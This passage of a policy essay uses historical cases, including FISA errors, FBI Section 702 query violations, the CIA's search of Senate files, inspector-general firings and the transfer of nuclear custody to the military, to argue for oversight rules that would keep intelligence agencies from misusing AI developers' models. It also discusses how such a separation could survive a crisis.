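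The members who knew about the program could do very little. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't evaluate the program without consulting his staff. He kept a sealed copy in the committee's secure offices. To cut off the program's funding, he would have had to persuade senators who weren't allowed to know what it was.

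Executive branch lawyers had more effect. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over parts of the program, and Bush agreed to changes. But when the department's ethics office began investigating the lawyers who had approved the program, Bush stopped the inquiry in 2006 by refusing the investigators clearances, which he granted the next year.

Several phone companies had helped the NSA from early on without telling the public. In 2008 Congress gave much of the surveillance a legal basis and protected the companies from lawsuits. An AI developer that secretly gave an agency its model might hope for the same treatment, so overseers can't count on the developer to tell them.

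### Errors in applications to the surveillance court

When the FBI wants to monitor someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent, it applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The target isn't there to object, so the judges depend on the FBI to be accurate. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. For example, the FBI had not told the court about Page's earlier relationship with another US agency. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, but did not accept the FBI's explanations for the errors.

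The same office then examined whether the Page case was unusual. FBI rules require agents to keep a file that supports every factual statement in an application, so auditors selected 29 applications from eight field offices and asked for the files. They could check only 25, because the FBI couldn't find the files for the other four. All 25 had apparent errors or unsupported statements, an average of about 20 each. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) incorrectly reported errors in all 29.

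Many of these were minor. The Justice Department eventually reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court and considered four of them material. It seems worse that the problem had gone unnoticed for so long. Earlier internal reviews had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications, but officials had not used the results to look for a pattern. The inspector general's office found a pattern because it had full access to the files and a clear rule to check them against.

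### The FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the same surveillance law lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. The FBI receives a small part of this collection and may search it for an American's name or phone number only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Like the model clause, this rule limits use to a specific purpose, and the FBI broke it on a large scale.

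DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) gives the fullest account. Starting in about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who audited the searches found more and more violations. In 2020 and 2021, FBI staff improperly searched for people arrested during protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. Some staff misunderstood the rule, and others didn't know they were searching this data because the FBI's systems included it unless the user opted out.

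The table shows the yearly totals alongside the changes made by the FBI and later by Congress. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | The FBI creates an internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Systems leave the data out unless the user asks for it; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more searches |
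| 2022 | 119,383 | The deputy director approves searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated negligence; lawyers approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Congress requires approval before each search, with an exception for threats to life, and an audit afterward |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The counting method changed during this period. The government first reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021, including repeated searches for the same term, according to TheBlaze's *The FBI conducted millions of warrantless searches on Americans' data last year*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), explains that the FBI began removing duplicates with the 2022 figures. The table's totals for 2020 and 2021 appear to exclude duplicates too. An encyclopedia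 article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, gives about 204,000 searches for 2022 under the old method. Searches fell from 2021 to 2022 by about 94% under the old method and 96% under the new one, so the change in counting explains very little of the drop.

The 2021 peak is also misleading because a single investigation into foreign hackers accounted for most of that year's increase, and because the FBI counted a whole batch of terms if one of them concerned an American. But even compared with 2020, the total for 2022 was 86% lower. Much of the drop followed the change to the default setting and the new approval rule for batches, which seem to have done more than several years of guidance and training.

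These totals include both lawful and unlawful searches. DOJ OIG found that violations had also fallen substantially by 2025 and that most of the remaining ones were clerical mistakes. Its evidence is limited because it covered only one year and relied on the Justice Department lawyers' judgments about individual searches. The FBI's deputy director, Dan Bongino, declined a voluntary interview, and DOJ OIG did not try to compel one, mainly because he had held the job for so little of the period under review.

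The totals also omit some searches. In August 2024 the lawyers discovered that a filter in the FBI's main system let users pull up the messages of particular people. They concluded that using the filter counted as a search, but the system had not recorded each use, so nobody could check whether past uses had been legal. An AI developer could make the same mistake by logging typed requests but not, for example, the answers that an agency reads in a shared test report.

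Several officials also told DOJ OIG they worried that tighter rules were leading staff to avoid searches they ought to run, and that staff might miss a threat as a result. Some employees spoke of "FISA jail" for people who broke the rules.

Internal checks proved easy to weaken. The FBI's audit office reported 96% compliance after the early reforms, according to HSToday. But when the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the office, its national security unit had only three employees and three contract auditors, with more than a dozen vacancies. In 2025, the FBI abolished the post of the official who led the office. At the NSA, which has had trouble with similar rules, the inspector general found that the agency hadn't finished building a system to prevent improper searches for Americans, according to POGO, a group that monitors the government.

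### When the CIA searched its overseers' computers

Overseers are vulnerable if they depend on equipment from the agency they oversee. When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's treatment of terrorism suspects, its staff read documents in a CIA building, on computers the CIA supplied. The committee understood that the agency would stay out of the staff's part of the network.

In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee that his agency had searched the committee staff's part of a computer network for an internal CIA review that it thought the staff shouldn't have. The CIA's acting general counsel also reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, described the search publicly in March, and Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate.

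The CIA's inspector general concluded in July that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and that the CIA had read some of the staff's emails. Brennan apologized. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a board that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline, partly because the two sides had never clearly agreed on the rules. The inspector general's review succeeded in that he found against his own agency. But everyone with the power to punish the employees worked for the executive branch, and the committee could do little except complain publicly.

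### The dismissals of January 2025

An inspector general who finds against an agency needs some protection from the president who controls it. The law doesn't limit the president's reasons for dismissing an inspector general, but it requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons specific to the case.

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without advance notice to Congress. Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that eight of them sued. The dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general, and those who sued had received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities," according to AccessWDUN (2025).

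In September Judge Ana Reyes found that President Trump had broken the law by firing the inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Trump could also have dismissed them again after giving proper notice, PYMNTS reported. Reyes put their claim for back pay on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire FTC commissioners, a case Trump has since won. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general of the Interior Department, hoped the ruling would lead to stronger protections, according to Government Executive (2025).

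The notice rule therefore did very little when the president ignored it. As of late 2026, no court appears to have reinstated any of the 17 inspectors general. Trump nominated replacements for several, including a former Republican congressman at the Labor Department. The offices still publish audits, but their independence is harder to judge. The critical reports on FBI searches and on CISA's plans came from the Justice and Homeland Security departments, the two whose inspectors general Trump had kept. Even at Justice, an acting inspector general was in charge by October 2025, according to DOJ OIG (2025). An acting inspector general has the same legal powers but may be more reluctant to anger the people who choose the permanent one.

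### What the 2026 elections change

Congress has been a weak check. In *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026), published by The Straits Times, Reuters described little scrutiny of the intelligence agencies in the first two years of Trump's second term. That is likely to change in January 2027. Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and a projected 251 to 268 House seats in the November elections, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Democrats prepare to take Congress* (2026).

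Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee, plans to investigate retaliatory firings and pressure on analysts. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy* that House Democrats will also examine the cuts to cyberdefense, and that their Senate colleagues will control confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies. None of the announced inquiries appears to focus on how agencies use their access to frontier models, though a committee could easily add that topic.

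The new chairs will be able to demand documents but may not get them. On the House Oversight Committee, a chair need only consult the senior minority member before issuing a subpoena, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). The White House counsel has already warned the committee's expected chair that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality," according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). If an official defies a subpoena, the House can refer the case to the Justice Department, but Attorney General Todd Blanche has told administration staff that he is their lawyer, according to Reid's *Democrats plan probes of Musk, Miller, corporate America after midterm rout* (2026). The House can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. It subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019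 and didn't hear from him until June 2021.

The elections don't give Democrats enough votes to impose a firewall by themselves. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats' best chance is probably to attach the rules to a defense or intelligence bill that the president wants to sign. They could also withhold money for security partnerships with developers until agencies accept the rules, but that would also delay the government's help with security.

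### Oversight requirements for a firewall

The developer should log every request on its own machines and protect the log against tampering, so that the agency can't edit it. The log should cover anything that gives the agency information from the model, including filters, summaries and shared reports. An agency's own account is a poor substitute for this log. GAO (2026) found that the FBI relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules for assessments, a type of early inquiry, and that the FBI thinks some breaches go unreported.

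A copy of the log should go to a second branch of government at the same time and be stored on computers that no intelligence agency runs. The Government Accountability Office could hold the copy for the intelligence committees, so it would still exist even if the president dismissed every inspector general.

The agency's inspector general should learn of each security arrangement before it starts, and all members of both intelligence committees should learn of it within, say, seven days. Each committee also needs several cleared staff who understand AI systems, along with a lawyer who can read the legal opinions. Otherwise its members, like Rockefeller, will be unable to evaluate what they are told. Forethought suggests bringing in experts on fellowships and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until it closed in 1995.

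Reporting deadlines should start when someone suspects a breach. Poor communication between the FBI and the Justice Department caused substantial delays in reporting violations to the surveillance court, and their lawyers often disagreed over basic definitions in the surveillance law, according to EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022). An agency could have 72 hours to report a suspected breach, even if its lawyers still disagree about whether it was one. The inspector general could then have 30 days to send the committees a first finding.

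Whistleblowers need a way to reach Congress that the agency can't block. Under current law, intelligence staff usually take a complaint for Congress to an inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. The agency's head then has seven days to forward it. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. The committees received it about six weeks after the officer filed it, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Under a firewall, staff of the agency, the developer and their contractors should be able to go directly to the committees' cleared staff, and should keep their jobs and clearances while the complaint is under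 review.

Finally, a serious breach should end the agency's access automatically. The Post Millennial reported that in 2022 the surveillance court's presiding judge suggested the court might have to limit how many FBI staff could see Section 702 data if violations continued. By then the problem was about six years old. A developer could instead issue passwords that expire every week and renew them only if the outside copy of the log is complete and the agency has filed its reports. Congress would set these conditions by law, since a court might treat a committee's vote to end access as an unlawful legislative veto.

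The automatic rule should apply to gaps in the log, hidden copies and use for a forbidden purpose. A typing error shouldn't trigger it, or staff may avoid necessary work, as some FBI officials feared. An agency that lost access could still send warnings and give advice.

### Reviewing more records than people can read

A complete log can be too long for anyone to read. Suppose an agency's automated tests send a model 100,000 requests a day, and ten of them serve a forbidden purpose. If reviewers read 1,000 requests chosen at random, they have about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of seeing at least one of the ten. They would need software to pick out suspicious requests, and probably another AI model to read them first.

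In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promises government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products over a year. It also plans to test tools that let authorized reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and software behind a government decision that involved AI. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible. OpenAI argues that overseeing the government is a job for public institutions, not for the company.

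The offer could meet a need, but OpenAI could also benefit from it. OpenAI sells models to the government, and free credits may turn overseers into paying customers. Easier oversight could also make agencies more comfortable buying its models. An inspector general who relied on OpenAI's tools might be slower to investigate an arrangement between OpenAI and the NSA. The tools also need records to examine, and many government contracts require the company to keep none.

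Overseers could accept the training and still pay for their main tools from public money. When they review an agency's use of one developer's model, they should use another developer's model, on machines they control, so that a flaw or hidden instruction in the first model is less likely to affect the review. To measure how well the review software works, staff who know the rules could add 50 invented violations to a copy of the log each month without telling the reviewers. If the software flagged only 30 of them, it would probably be missing many real violations too.

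## Keeping the separation during a crisis

A firewall that works in ordinary months could still fail in the week after a serious attack. If a foreign service broke into a developer's network, officials and executives would both have good reasons to suspend the limits for a few days, and they might never get around to restoring them. Scholars have argued for decades about whether emergency powers outlast emergencies. Crises weakened two older American separations, one for nuclear weapons and one for surveillance.

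### The crisis ratchet

The best-known account comes from Robert Higgs, an American economist who favors small government. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argued that government powers grow in an emergency and don't return fully to their earlier path. His main cases were the two world wars and the Great Depression. He divides each episode into five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government grows slowly.
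2. When the crisis begins, it takes on new powers quickly.
3. It keeps them while the crisis lasts.
4. Afterward it gives up some of them, but not all.
5. Slow growth resumes from a higher level than the old trend would have reached.

The lasting effect of a crisis on government access is measured against the earlier trend rather than the level just before the crisis. Suppose 20 agency staff have accounts on a developer's systems, and the number has been growing by 10% a year. An intrusion raises it to 200, and two years later it has fallen to 40. Without the intrusion it would have reached 20 × 1.1², or about 24, so by this measure the crisis added about 16 accounts, not 20.

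Higgs cares more about the scope of government authority than about spending. Hiring more soldiers at market wages makes a government bigger, but drafting them gives it a new power. He thinks governments turn to commands in a crisis partly because commands hide the cost. Taxpayers notice a higher tax bill, but the income that a conscript gives up appears in no budget. An agency would face a similar temptation with an AI model. Buying emergency access would take a contract and an appropriation, while using an account it already had for security work would seem free.

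Some powers survive because the officials and companies that benefit from them resist losing them. Others stay in the law books until someone needs them again, as when Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a law from World War I. Bradley (2013) describes the legal worry that a precedent from an emergency could distort the law in more normal times.

Higgs particularly emphasizes how emergency controls change people's beliefs. People who live under the controls find that some of the disasters they feared don't happen. Administrators get better at running the controls, and nobody practices managing without them, so the next proposal meets less resistance. If an agency ran a developer's model for a month during an intrusion and nothing visibly went wrong, many people would conclude that the ban had been too cautious. That would be a poor inference, because they wouldn't see most misuse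 of a model.

Leicht predicts something similar with AI, where separate scares over distillation, misuse and theft will each produce restrictions that begin as overreach, weaken after protests and then stay in force. The government reversed its suspension of Fable 5 within about two months while the early-access system from the same summer remained, but one summer is far too short to establish a ratchet.

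### How well the evidence supports it

The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had described a similar pattern in 1961. They found that British public spending from 1890 to 1955 rose in steps around the world wars, which they called the displacement effect. In their view, voters in peacetime tolerate only a certain level of tax, a war raises that level, and governments then find other uses for the money. On this account, the ratchet depends partly on what people have got used to, as Higgs later argued.

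US federal spending rose from 2.5% of national output in 1913 to 22.5% in 1990, according to Holcombe's *The Growth of the Federal Government in the 1920s*, but growth alone doesn't show that crises caused it. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) examined the figures since 1800 and saw apparent ratchets around the Civil War, both world wars and the Depression. After he allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of one year's budget to resemble the last, only World War I and the Depression still stood out clearly, and both coincided with a broader change in the growth rate early in the 20th century. This considerably weakens the claim about spending. It weakens the claim about authority less, because a power to seize a factory or run a model may cost almost nothing.

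The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003) raise a more basic objection to the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies*, where they defend letting constitutional limits relax during an emergency. They argue that the theory has no mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling. They also find its assumptions about the people who consent to the changes implausible, since legislators who knew that a power would be permanent could refuse to grant it. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of presidential power, and they point out that individual rights have grown too. Changed beliefs could be the missing mechanism, but they are hard to measure.

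Emergency powers have also ended. In 1921 the Supreme Court upheld emergency rent control in Washington, in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Three years later Holmes wrote another opinion, in which he refused to assume that the emergency still existed. *Holmes on Emergencies* calls this kind of review "ex post sunsetting," in which judges end a measure once the facts that justified it no longer hold.

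Congress cut back much more in the 1970s, after Watergate and revelations about spying on Americans. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on four old emergencies, one dating from 1933. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required warrants for surveillance that presidents had ordered on their own. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 stopped the NSA from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, which had begun under the secret program of 2001. The NSA shut down the smaller replacement system in 2019.

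So the strong version of the thesis, that powers never recede, is wrong. But in both cases the public had to find out first. The 1970s reforms followed years of secret abuses, and the 2015 law came almost 14 years after the collection began and two years after Edward Snowden exposed it. Anyone designing an AI firewall should therefore assume that powers can be rolled back after a crisis, but probably only if someone reveals how agencies are using them.

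### Civilian custody of nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of American nuclear weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians. The president could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, so this separation had an override from the beginning.

Military leaders soon asked for custody of the bombs because they wanted instant access and thought the people who would use the weapons in battle should handle and repair them beforehand. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the military had no experience of storing or maintaining them. The dispute peaked during the Soviet blockade of Berlin in June 1948. President Truman sent bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States, and in July he refused Defense Secretary James Forrestal's request to transfer them to the military. *History of the Custody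 and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), lists public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, and the general world situation among his reasons.

The separation formally survived that crisis, but the military took over the work. By 1950 one storage site had 11 commission employees and about 500 military staff, who inspected, maintained and guarded the weapons. The commission didn't have the staff to do this without them and had no alternative plan. Its staff were already considering a proposal to give up the non-nuclear parts.

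The Korean War then made the transfers seem urgent. In the summer of 1950 Truman let the military keep non-nuclear parts in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, which would save time if war spread. The nuclear cores stayed with the commission. On April 6, 1951, Truman authorized the transfer of some cores as well. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* gives the same date. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, heard about the military's request and called the White House, but the president had already decided.

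| Year | Weapons in the stockpile | Who held them |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | The commission |
| 1948 | 56 | The commission |
| 1949 | 169 | The commission, with soldiers doing much of the work |
| 1951 | 438 | The military gets its first few nuclear cores |
| 1952 | 832 | The military gets more non-nuclear parts overseas |
| 1953 | 1,161 | The military gets cores for about half of its non-nuclear parts |
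| 1955 | 2,280 | The commission keeps custody of the largest weapons, even at military bases |
| 1957 | 5,828 | Military officers act as the commission's custodians at those bases |
| 1959 | 12,305 | The military holds about 82% |
| 1966 | About 30,000 | The commission keeps at most 1,800, about 6% |
| 1967 | | The military takes custody of all finished weapons |

The mid-1950s arrangement is the most instructive for a firewall. President Eisenhower wanted civilian custody of weapons with yields above 600 kilotons, so the commission sent civilians to live on bases and ships. The military complained about delays, and the defense secretary warned that a civilian aboard a ship might reveal what it was carrying. The solution was to name the military commanders as the commission's representatives. Civilian custody then meant that an officer guarded the weapons for the commission. An AI custodian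 that appointed agency staff as its deputies during an intrusion would repeat this mistake.

In 1956 the president also approved in advance the automatic transfer of every finished weapon if a senior commander declared a defense emergency. The rule addressed a real problem, since a practice alert the year before had revealed serious delays, but it let the people who wanted the weapons decide when the exception applied. A revision in 1960 required an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone above them.

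War explains when the transfers began better than it explains why they continued. By the 1960s many warheads were on missiles that crews had to be able to launch within minutes, and a separate custodian could have delayed them. That fits Posner and Vermeule's argument about technology. Beliefs had also changed. In 1966 the commission itself proposed giving up its last weapons because it saw no practical purpose in keeping them and could save 36 jobs and $293,000 a year.

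### The committee and the coded locks

Congress had its own oversight body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. From 1954 the Defense Department had to keep it fully informed. When Congress changed the law in 1958, defense officials told the committee that they would keep the nuclear parts of weapons separate from the aircraft and missiles that carried them. In 1960 Representative Chet Holifield led a group to Europe and found American weapons on allied aircraft that were ready to take off. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the committee doubted that a few American guards amounted to the possession the law required.

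*Guarding the Guardians*, a study of civilian control over nuclear weapons, treats where to put a weapon and how ready to keep it as operational decisions. These decisions seemed to concern readiness rather than control. Small operational changes can erode a separation without anyone proposing to end it. Agency staff who ask for a standing account so they can respond faster next time would be making such a change.

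Holifield's group recommended putting a coded lock, called a permissive action link, on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. President Kennedy ordered such locks for weapons there in 1962. Soldiers can hold a locked weapon but can't arm it without the code. The locks restored some of the control that custody had once provided, without requiring a civilian next to each bomb.

A lock works only if people manage its codes well. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. The locks restrain soldiers, allies and thieves, but not a president. An equivalent lock for an AI model would let an agency guard the weights but not decrypt them, and someone outside the executive branch would hold the keys.

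### The wall between intelligence and criminal investigators

A surveillance warrant for foreign intelligence is easier to get than an ordinary criminal wiretap. Courts therefore worried that prosecutors would use intelligence warrants to avoid the stricter rules, and they approved this surveillance only when its main purpose was intelligence. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures to keep intelligence and criminal investigations apart, a separation people came to call "the wall." Intelligence agents could tell prosecutors about serious crimes, but prosecutors couldn't direct the surveillance.

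FBI staff soon treated the wall as much stricter than it was. In August 2001 intelligence agents were looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would help hijack a plane on September 11. An FBI analyst told a criminal investigator in New York that he couldn't join the search. The 9/11 Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules. Nobody can know whether more agents would have found al-Mihdhar in time.

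Attorney General John Ashcroft told the 9/11 Commission in 2004 that the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations was the greatest structural cause of the failure to prevent the attacks, although his deputy had reaffirmed the 1995 procedures in August 2001. Congress had already changed the test for an intelligence warrant through the Patriot Act, which became law 45 days after the attacks. The act required foreign intelligence to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, rather than "the purpose."

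In May 2002 the surveillance court tried to preserve part of the wall by barring prosecutors from directing the surveillance. The government appealed to a special review court, which had never heard a case. In November the review court ruled that the 1978 law had never required the wall as the Justice Department had understood it, and that the Patriot Act let prosecutors take part. The government was the only party, though civil liberties groups filed briefs. The Patriot Act's change to the law was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended it briefly and then made it permanent in 2006.

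The 9/11 Commission thought the new freedom to share information was, on balance, beneficial. But the history suggests that confusion about a separation can destroy it as easily as ambition can. If an NSA analyst delayed warning an AI developer because she thought the firewall forbade it, and the weights were stolen that night, Congress might repeal the whole arrangement. Everyone who works under a firewall should therefore have a short list of help that never needs a waiver, with warnings at the top, and should practice using it.

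### Predictions for an AI firewall

These two cases suggest some predictions about what to watch for in a crisis. The sample is small, so the predictions are guesses, and a real crisis could prove them wrong.

| Prediction | Precedent | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials first waive the limits on something that can't run the model alone, such as a copy of the encrypted weights | The military got the non-nuclear parts before the cores | The first waiver covers readable weights or direct use of the model |
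| The agency's operational staff ask first, and the developer or custodian eventually agrees that the limit is a nuisance | The military asked for years, and the commission proposed the final transfer itself | The custodian refuses and keeps its keys through the crisis |
| A procedure for faster access outlasts the crisis | The automatic transfer of 1956 | The procedure ends, and the number of agency accounts returns to its old trend within two years |
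| Officials blame the firewall before anyone has investigated | The Patriot Act passed long before the 9/11 Commission reported | Congress waits for an inquiry before it changes the rules |

Testing the third prediction requires a count of agency accounts from before the crisis, so a developer should start keeping count as soon as the government begins helping with security.

### An intruder in the network

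Suppose an informant tells the NSA on a Monday that a foreign intelligence service has been inside an AI developer's network for 30 days. As in the earlier example, the developer's model has 1,000 gigabytes of weights, and its hardware lets out at most 10 gigabytes of data a day.

On Monday, the NSA warns the developer, which it can do without a waiver, and the developer disconnects the machines that hold the weights. If the hardware limit has held, the intruders have at most 300 gigabytes (30 days at 10 gigabytes a day), less than a third of the model. They would have needed another 70 days to copy the rest. Knowing this makes the situation less desperate and weakens the case for suspending every rule at once. The calculation is worthless if the intruders could reach the limiting hardware or had help from someone carrying drives out.

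On Tuesday, the developer's engineers find that the intruders have altered software on some of the machines. They don't know how to remove it, so they ask the NSA's experts to take over as administrators. The developer can first move the encrypted weights to clean machines and cancel the keys on the infected ones. The experts can then have full control of the infected machines without being able to run the model. Moving the weights might take several hours and destroy some evidence. If there are no clean machines, the developer needs a waiver that lets the experts work on named machines for a fixed time while the developer's staff watch.

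On Wednesday, an official proposes copying the weights to a government site in case the intruders are still in the developer's buildings. Copying the weights needs the second lock, so the trustees have to decide. They should ask whether the developer could turn the model off or move it to another of its own sites. If neither would work, the government could store a copy that stays encrypted, while the developer and trustees keep the keys. That would protect against loss of the weights, but given the nuclear history, it's also the kind of first step to be wary of. The trustees should approve it only with a date for destroying the copy.

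On Friday, the NSA learns that the same foreign service is preparing to attack hospitals. It wants the developer's unreleased model to search hospital software for flaws before the attackers find them. The purpose is good, but the task doesn't help protect the model. The developer could run the search itself and send the results to the hospitals and software makers. If the agency needs to direct the work, it can buy access under an emergency contract both sides drafted in advance. It should pay the ordinary price and report the amount to Congress, so the use doesn't look free.

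A month later, the intruders seem to have gone, but the agency asks to keep its accounts in case they return. A temporary arrangement is most likely to become permanent at this point, because the request is small and everyone is grateful for the help. The accounts should already have expired, and the agency should have to apply for new ones with a new reason.

### Waivers that expire

Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. The same standard could apply to a firewall. Some flexibility is worth having, so the aim should be to waive only as much of the firewall as the emergency requires and to restore it afterward.

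The simplest device is an expiry date, but it achieves little when the person who holds the power can also renew it, as under the National Emergencies Act. An emergency under that Act ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now needs either the president's agreement or enough votes to override him.

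An emergency waiver of the separation should last about 72 hours, and someone other than the agency and the developer should decide whether to renew it. Software could enforce the deadline by canceling the agency's passwords. In a real emergency, however, access could end while experts are still removing an intruder. A short automatic grace period for finishing work in progress would reduce that danger, although agencies might learn to rely on it.

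### Approval by a second branch

A judge could approve each waiver, which would avoid the flaw in the Insurrection Act that lets the person who wants the power decide whether the emergency exists. But an intruder can do a lot of damage while lawyers write an application. Surveillance law deals with this problem by letting the attorney general start first and seek approval afterward. Congress has twice expanded this emergency exception, extending the deadline for approval from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours after the attacks of 2001 and to seven days in 2008.

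Judges also tend to agree with the government when they're frightened or poorly informed. Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, argue that courts are worse placed to correct democratic failures during emergencies than in normal times. That is a good reason not to expect judges to refuse many applications. But applying would still force the agency to state what it will do, on which machines, and when it will stop, which would make it much easier to hold the agency to those limits later. The agency could start helping on infected machines at once and apply within 24 hours, but it should get approval before copying weights.

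### Votes that get harder to win

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that emergency powers should need a larger majority each time Congress renews them. A simple majority could grant them for two months, and later renewals would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60%. A rising threshold reverses the usual advantage of existing policies by making emergency powers harder to keep, since supporters have to keep persuading more people that the emergency continues.

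In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2011) criticizes Ackerman's ideas on emergency powers. No theory is needed to see that, unless the thresholds are in the constitution, a Congress frightened enough to grant the powers can change them by ordinary law. In a long emergency, 21 senators could also end help that the other 79 considered essential.

Rising thresholds work badly with a small group of keyholders. In the earlier example of five commissioners, requiring all five keys instead of four makes deadlock about five times as likely. A renewal could then fail because one person was ill. Rising thresholds are better suited to a legislature deciding whether to continue a program for months than to trustees deciding whether to open a machine immediately.

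### Automatic publication

Secret powers are the hardest to take back, and publishing waivers would address this problem. The developer or an outside body could publish a notice 30 days after any waiver, stating which rule officials waived, for how long, and whether the access has ended. The public would learn of each waiver without a leak, and officials would know from the start that this would happen.

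In a real emergency, intruders could learn from a notice that they have been discovered, or use it to identify the informant. A judge could delay publication by 30 days at a time, as long as the published list still showed that a waiver existed. Even that listing could alarm a foreign service or the developer's investors. But the notice needn't describe the attack, and most intruders will realize they've lost access well within 30 days.

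### Hardware that has no override

The strictest safeguard is hardware that can't do what the firewall forbids. If a secure weight module had no command for exporting readable weights, no one could use it to export them, including a president, a judge or the developer's own chief executive. Waivers would be impossible, so they wouldn't need expiry dates. The restriction would hold even if people were frightened or flattered, or if everyone's beliefs about the firewall had changed.

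The firewall could do serious harm. If the module broke, or intruders triggered the mechanism that erases its secrets, the developer could lose a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. It could keep a spare copy in a second module, but both might share the same flaw. Investigators couldn't look inside the module to see what an intruder had done. And if the developer's buildings were all unsafe while hospitals depended on the model to defend themselves, the developer might have to shut it down and leave them without that defense, because it couldn't move the weights to a safe government site in a usable form.

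Hardware locks with no override make the most sense for copying and retraining the models, because misuse there can't be undone and emergencies rarely require either. Access to infected machines needs a waiver that a person can grant within minutes. The rules should separate these acts before any attack, because officials who can only waive all the restrictions at once will probably do so. Even then, a president could use compulsory powers to take over the company and order its staff to train another copy on machines without the locks.

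A crisis could also help to establish a firewall. Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Political Change*, stress that political upheaval can do good, since emergencies have often freed governments from deadlock. An intrusion at an AI developer might persuade Congress to pass a firewall, especially if the bill were already written. In the week of the intrusion, Congress would probably be choosing between that bill and one that simply gave the agencies more access.
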